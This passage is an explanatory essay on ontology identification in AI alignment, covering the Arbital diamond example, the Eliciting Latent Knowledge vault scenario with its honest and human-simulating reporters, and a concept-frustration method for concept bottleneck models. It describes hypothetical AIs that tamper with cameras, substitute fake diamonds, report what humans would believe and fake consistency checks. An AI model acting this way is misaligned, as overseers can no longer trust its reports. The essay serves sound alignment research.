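An agent's prior is the set of hypotheses it starts with and the probability it gives to each. The legible ontology that Arbital suggests depends on transparent priors, which allow only hypotheses written in a language whose categories people know how to find. These hypotheses could be causal models, which state what influences what. A goal could then refer to "the cause of these pictures of diamonds", a phrase with no clear meaning inside an arbitrary program. This restriction need not make the agent worse at prediction, because a causal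 model can represent any program.

Designers could search such a model for diamond by its structure, looking for things made of six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, each bonded to four others of the same kind. A program could repeat the search whenever the agent revised its model, so nobody would have to find diamond again by hand.

Searching by cause is harder because a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light the diamond reflects, the diamond itself, the pressure that formed it underground and the laws of physics. The labelled pictures would have to rule out every cause except the diamond. This resembles the problem of reasoning shortcuts, where several readings of a concept fit all the labels.

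A language that can represent any program can also represent a simulation, so the simplest causal model might be one that simulates some other program with diamonds hidden inside it. That would bring back the difficulty the language was meant to remove.

Another idea is to attach the goal to a high-level category, such as "that hard, sparkly stuff", and let the agent revise its account of what the stuff is made of. A CBM's named variables would suit this approach because they describe things at the level people normally use. But *Ontology identification* notes that little formal theory explains how an agent should reason with several levels of description or update the links between them.

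A commenter on Arbital objects that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define, the commenter argues, that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to diamond in it. The commenter calls this an obvious dead end for real goals and an almost equally obvious one for diamonds, but accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem. An earlier commenter suggests that an agent could learn what "programmer" means from what it perceives, then use the same method to relearn it under new physics.

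The objection is convincing against AIXI-atomic, whose designers fix all of its physics in advance. It applies less to a CBM, whose concept predictor learns from examples what each name refers to. Whether this holds the goal in place when the agent's picture of the world changes depends on what the predictor learns from those examples.

### An AI that thinks in quantum fields

A related puzzle, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the pointers problem, is what the variables in an agent's model correspond to in the world. Christiano, Cotra and Xu regard it as essentially the same as ontology identification in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021).

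In a standard toy case, an AI predicts everything by calculating quantum fields. Its model includes the fields that make up people, so it can predict what they will say and hold conversations with them. But it doesn't reason with the concepts of a person, a company or a diamond. To give it a goal about diamonds, someone would have to describe them as patterns in the fields. No real system could do these calculations, but the case is meant to show that an AI could be highly capable, and good at talking to people, without thinking in human concepts.

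One reply is that such an AI could do the translation itself, much as physicists can solve a school mechanics problem without using relativity. It could accurately predict whether a person would call something a diamond. But a goal built on that prediction would be about what people would say, and a good enough fake diamond would satisfy it.

### What is true and what a person would believe

Christiano and colleagues study this difference using an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera would show after each plan, and people judge the plan by that footage. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and their footage would still look fine.

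The predictor must represent the tampering in some way, because it correctly predicts the misleading footage. The designers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's internal values. They can train it only on situations that people understand well enough to label.

At least two kinds of reporter would fit those labels. A direct translator finds the answer in the predictor's model and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the list of actions.

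| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is untouched | yes | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | yes | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes it after faking the camera feed | no | "no" | "yes" |

When the labels are correct, the two reporters have the same training loss, so training doesn't favor the honest one. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it copies the mistakes.

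A CBM's concept predictor has a similar problem. The "bone spur" labels for the knee x-rays record what radiologists marked, so a variable that predicts what a radiologist would mark fits the labels at least as well as one that detects bone spurs. The two variables differ on x-rays that would mislead a radiologist. If the predictor learns the first, an agent trying to raise it would have a reason to produce such x-rays. This problem is separate from leakage, and more labels of the same kind would not fix it. Labels that don't come from human judgement, such as those read from an Atari game's memory, avoid it.

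*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) supports the general concern. It proves that no feedback-based training that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. The theorem does not rule out methods that usually work or methods that examine the agent's internal workings. CBM training does act on an internal variable, but the labels constrain that variable's values only on the training examples, so a similar ambiguity remains.

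### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues first looked for better training data. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to trick the observers, and then label what really happened. This would expose a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that reasons as well as any person could. The second reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no person knew.

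AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but explaining everything the predictor has learned could take far more resources than training it. People could instead adopt whichever model of the world predicts best. If that model has no category for diamonds, which is possible, they would face the ontology identification problem again.

The researchers also considered penalties that might favour the direct translator. A penalty on complexity could do this when the AI's model is small, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, whereas a translator needs only definitions. But as the AI's model grows, the simulator's model of a person stays the same size, while the translator can keep getting more complex. Suppose, with invented numbers, that simulating a person takes a million parameters and translation takes one parameter for every ten variables in the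 AI's model. Beyond ten million variables, the penalty would favour the simulator.

Another test looks for odd relationships between a reporter's answers. Suppose a certain pattern of memory use lets the AI corrupt the camera, but people who notice the pattern think it is harmless. When the pattern occurs, the AI's model assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A direct translator reports the two events as independent.

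A human simulator reports what a person would infer from the reassuring footage. A person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, and either is enough to explain the footage. The simulator therefore reports each about 25% of the time but both together only about 0.5% of the time, compared with about 6% if the events were independent. This negative correlation shows that the reporter is using a different model from the predictor's. The researchers warn that a more elaborate reporter could learn to fake the expected correlations.

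The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's. According to its 2021 report, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", AIs probably won't differ from people mainly by using deeper physics. Messy differences, where an AI's internal workings don't match any concept a person would recognise, are a greater worry. The report leaves open whether ontology identification made up 5% or 50% of the remaining problem.

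### When named concepts contradict each other

Relationships between concepts can also show that a vocabulary is incomplete. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect an unnamed concept that makes the named ones inconsistent with each other.

The researchers give the example of a person who believes the Earth is flat and describes places by their distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but both can shrink as a traveller goes underground. On a sphere of radius 1, a point on the equator is about 1.57 from each pole, measured along the surface. At a depth of 0.5, both distances are about 0.79, measured along the smaller sphere. The missing concept is depth, and the researchers call such a concept frustrating.

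Their method trains three models on the internal values of a foundation model:

- An ordinary classifier learns the task.
- A CBM learns a direction in the space of internal values for each named concept.
- A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks these values into features without using labels, supplies directions for possible unnamed concepts.

The method then measures the similarity of each pair of directions on a scale from −1 to 1. Let Z be the similarity between two named concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an unnamed feature. The three are frustrated if:

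sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁ × S₂)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two polar distances have a similarity Z of −0.6, and that their similarities to depth are −0.5 and −0.4. The product of the similarities to depth is +0.2, so the two distances should be positively similar to each other. But Z is negative, so the concepts are frustrated, with a strength of 0.2. The score for a pair of named concepts is the strength of its worst conflict with any feature.

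Ordinary geometric similarity doesn't work well here because it counts differences that are irrelevant to the task. The researchers instead weight directions by their effect on the ordinary classifier:

F = average of p(1 − p) g gᵀ

similarity of q and d = qᵀFd / √(qᵀFq × dᵀFd)

Here q and d are the two directions, p is the classifier's predicted probability, and g is the direction in which its score rises fastest. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the classifier is unsure, and the average covers only inputs near its decision boundary. If g were the same for every input, every similarity would be +1 or −1, and the sign rule could never find a conflict. The method therefore needs a nonlinear classifier, for which g varies between inputs.

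The weighted score was higher for a round Earth than for a flat one in 50 simulations of each (p = 0.0054). Ordinary similarity did not differ reliably between the two (p = 0.118).

The researchers then generated 600 datasets, controlling how the unnamed concepts related to the named ones. Frustration made CBMs less accurate on both the task and the concepts, and distorted the relationships between predicted concepts. The ordinary classifier was about as accurate with frustration as when the unnamed concepts reinforced the named ones, so frustration had not simply made the task harder.

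For data like these, with normally distributed concepts and linear relationships, Parisini and colleagues derived the best accuracy that the named concepts allow:

accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √((T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / N)

T₁ is the signal in the named concepts, and T₃ is the part of the unnamed signal that a model can recover from them. T₂ is positive when these two signals reinforce each other and negative when they conflict. N is the signal that the model can't recover, plus noise. If T₁ and N are both 1 and T₃ is 0.25, changing T₂ from 0.5 to −0.5 lowers the best accuracy from about 81% to 65%.

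The method also gave the expected result on two real tasks. One was to detect sarcasm in news headlines, using positive and negative sentiment as the named concepts and leaving out sentiment strength. The other was to tell gulls from terns, using white upperparts and a gull-like shape but leaving out a solid wing pattern. In both, frustration between the two named concepts was higher when the third concept was missing than when the CBM included it (p = 0.0488).

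This evidence is modest because each comparison used ten overlapping splits of one dataset, and the researchers chose third concepts they already knew would conflict with the first two. The method may also miss unnamed concepts that are unrelated to the named ones. In the three-number model, for example, z was independent of x and y, so leaving it out caused leakage without creating this kind of conflict.

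If the method did warn designers that an agent's vocabulary was incomplete, adding a concept could change the agent's goal. The CBMs with the third concept learned different directions for the first two, so the variable for "white upperparts" responded to images slightly differently. A goal written over that variable would keep its wording, but designers would have to check again what it referred to.
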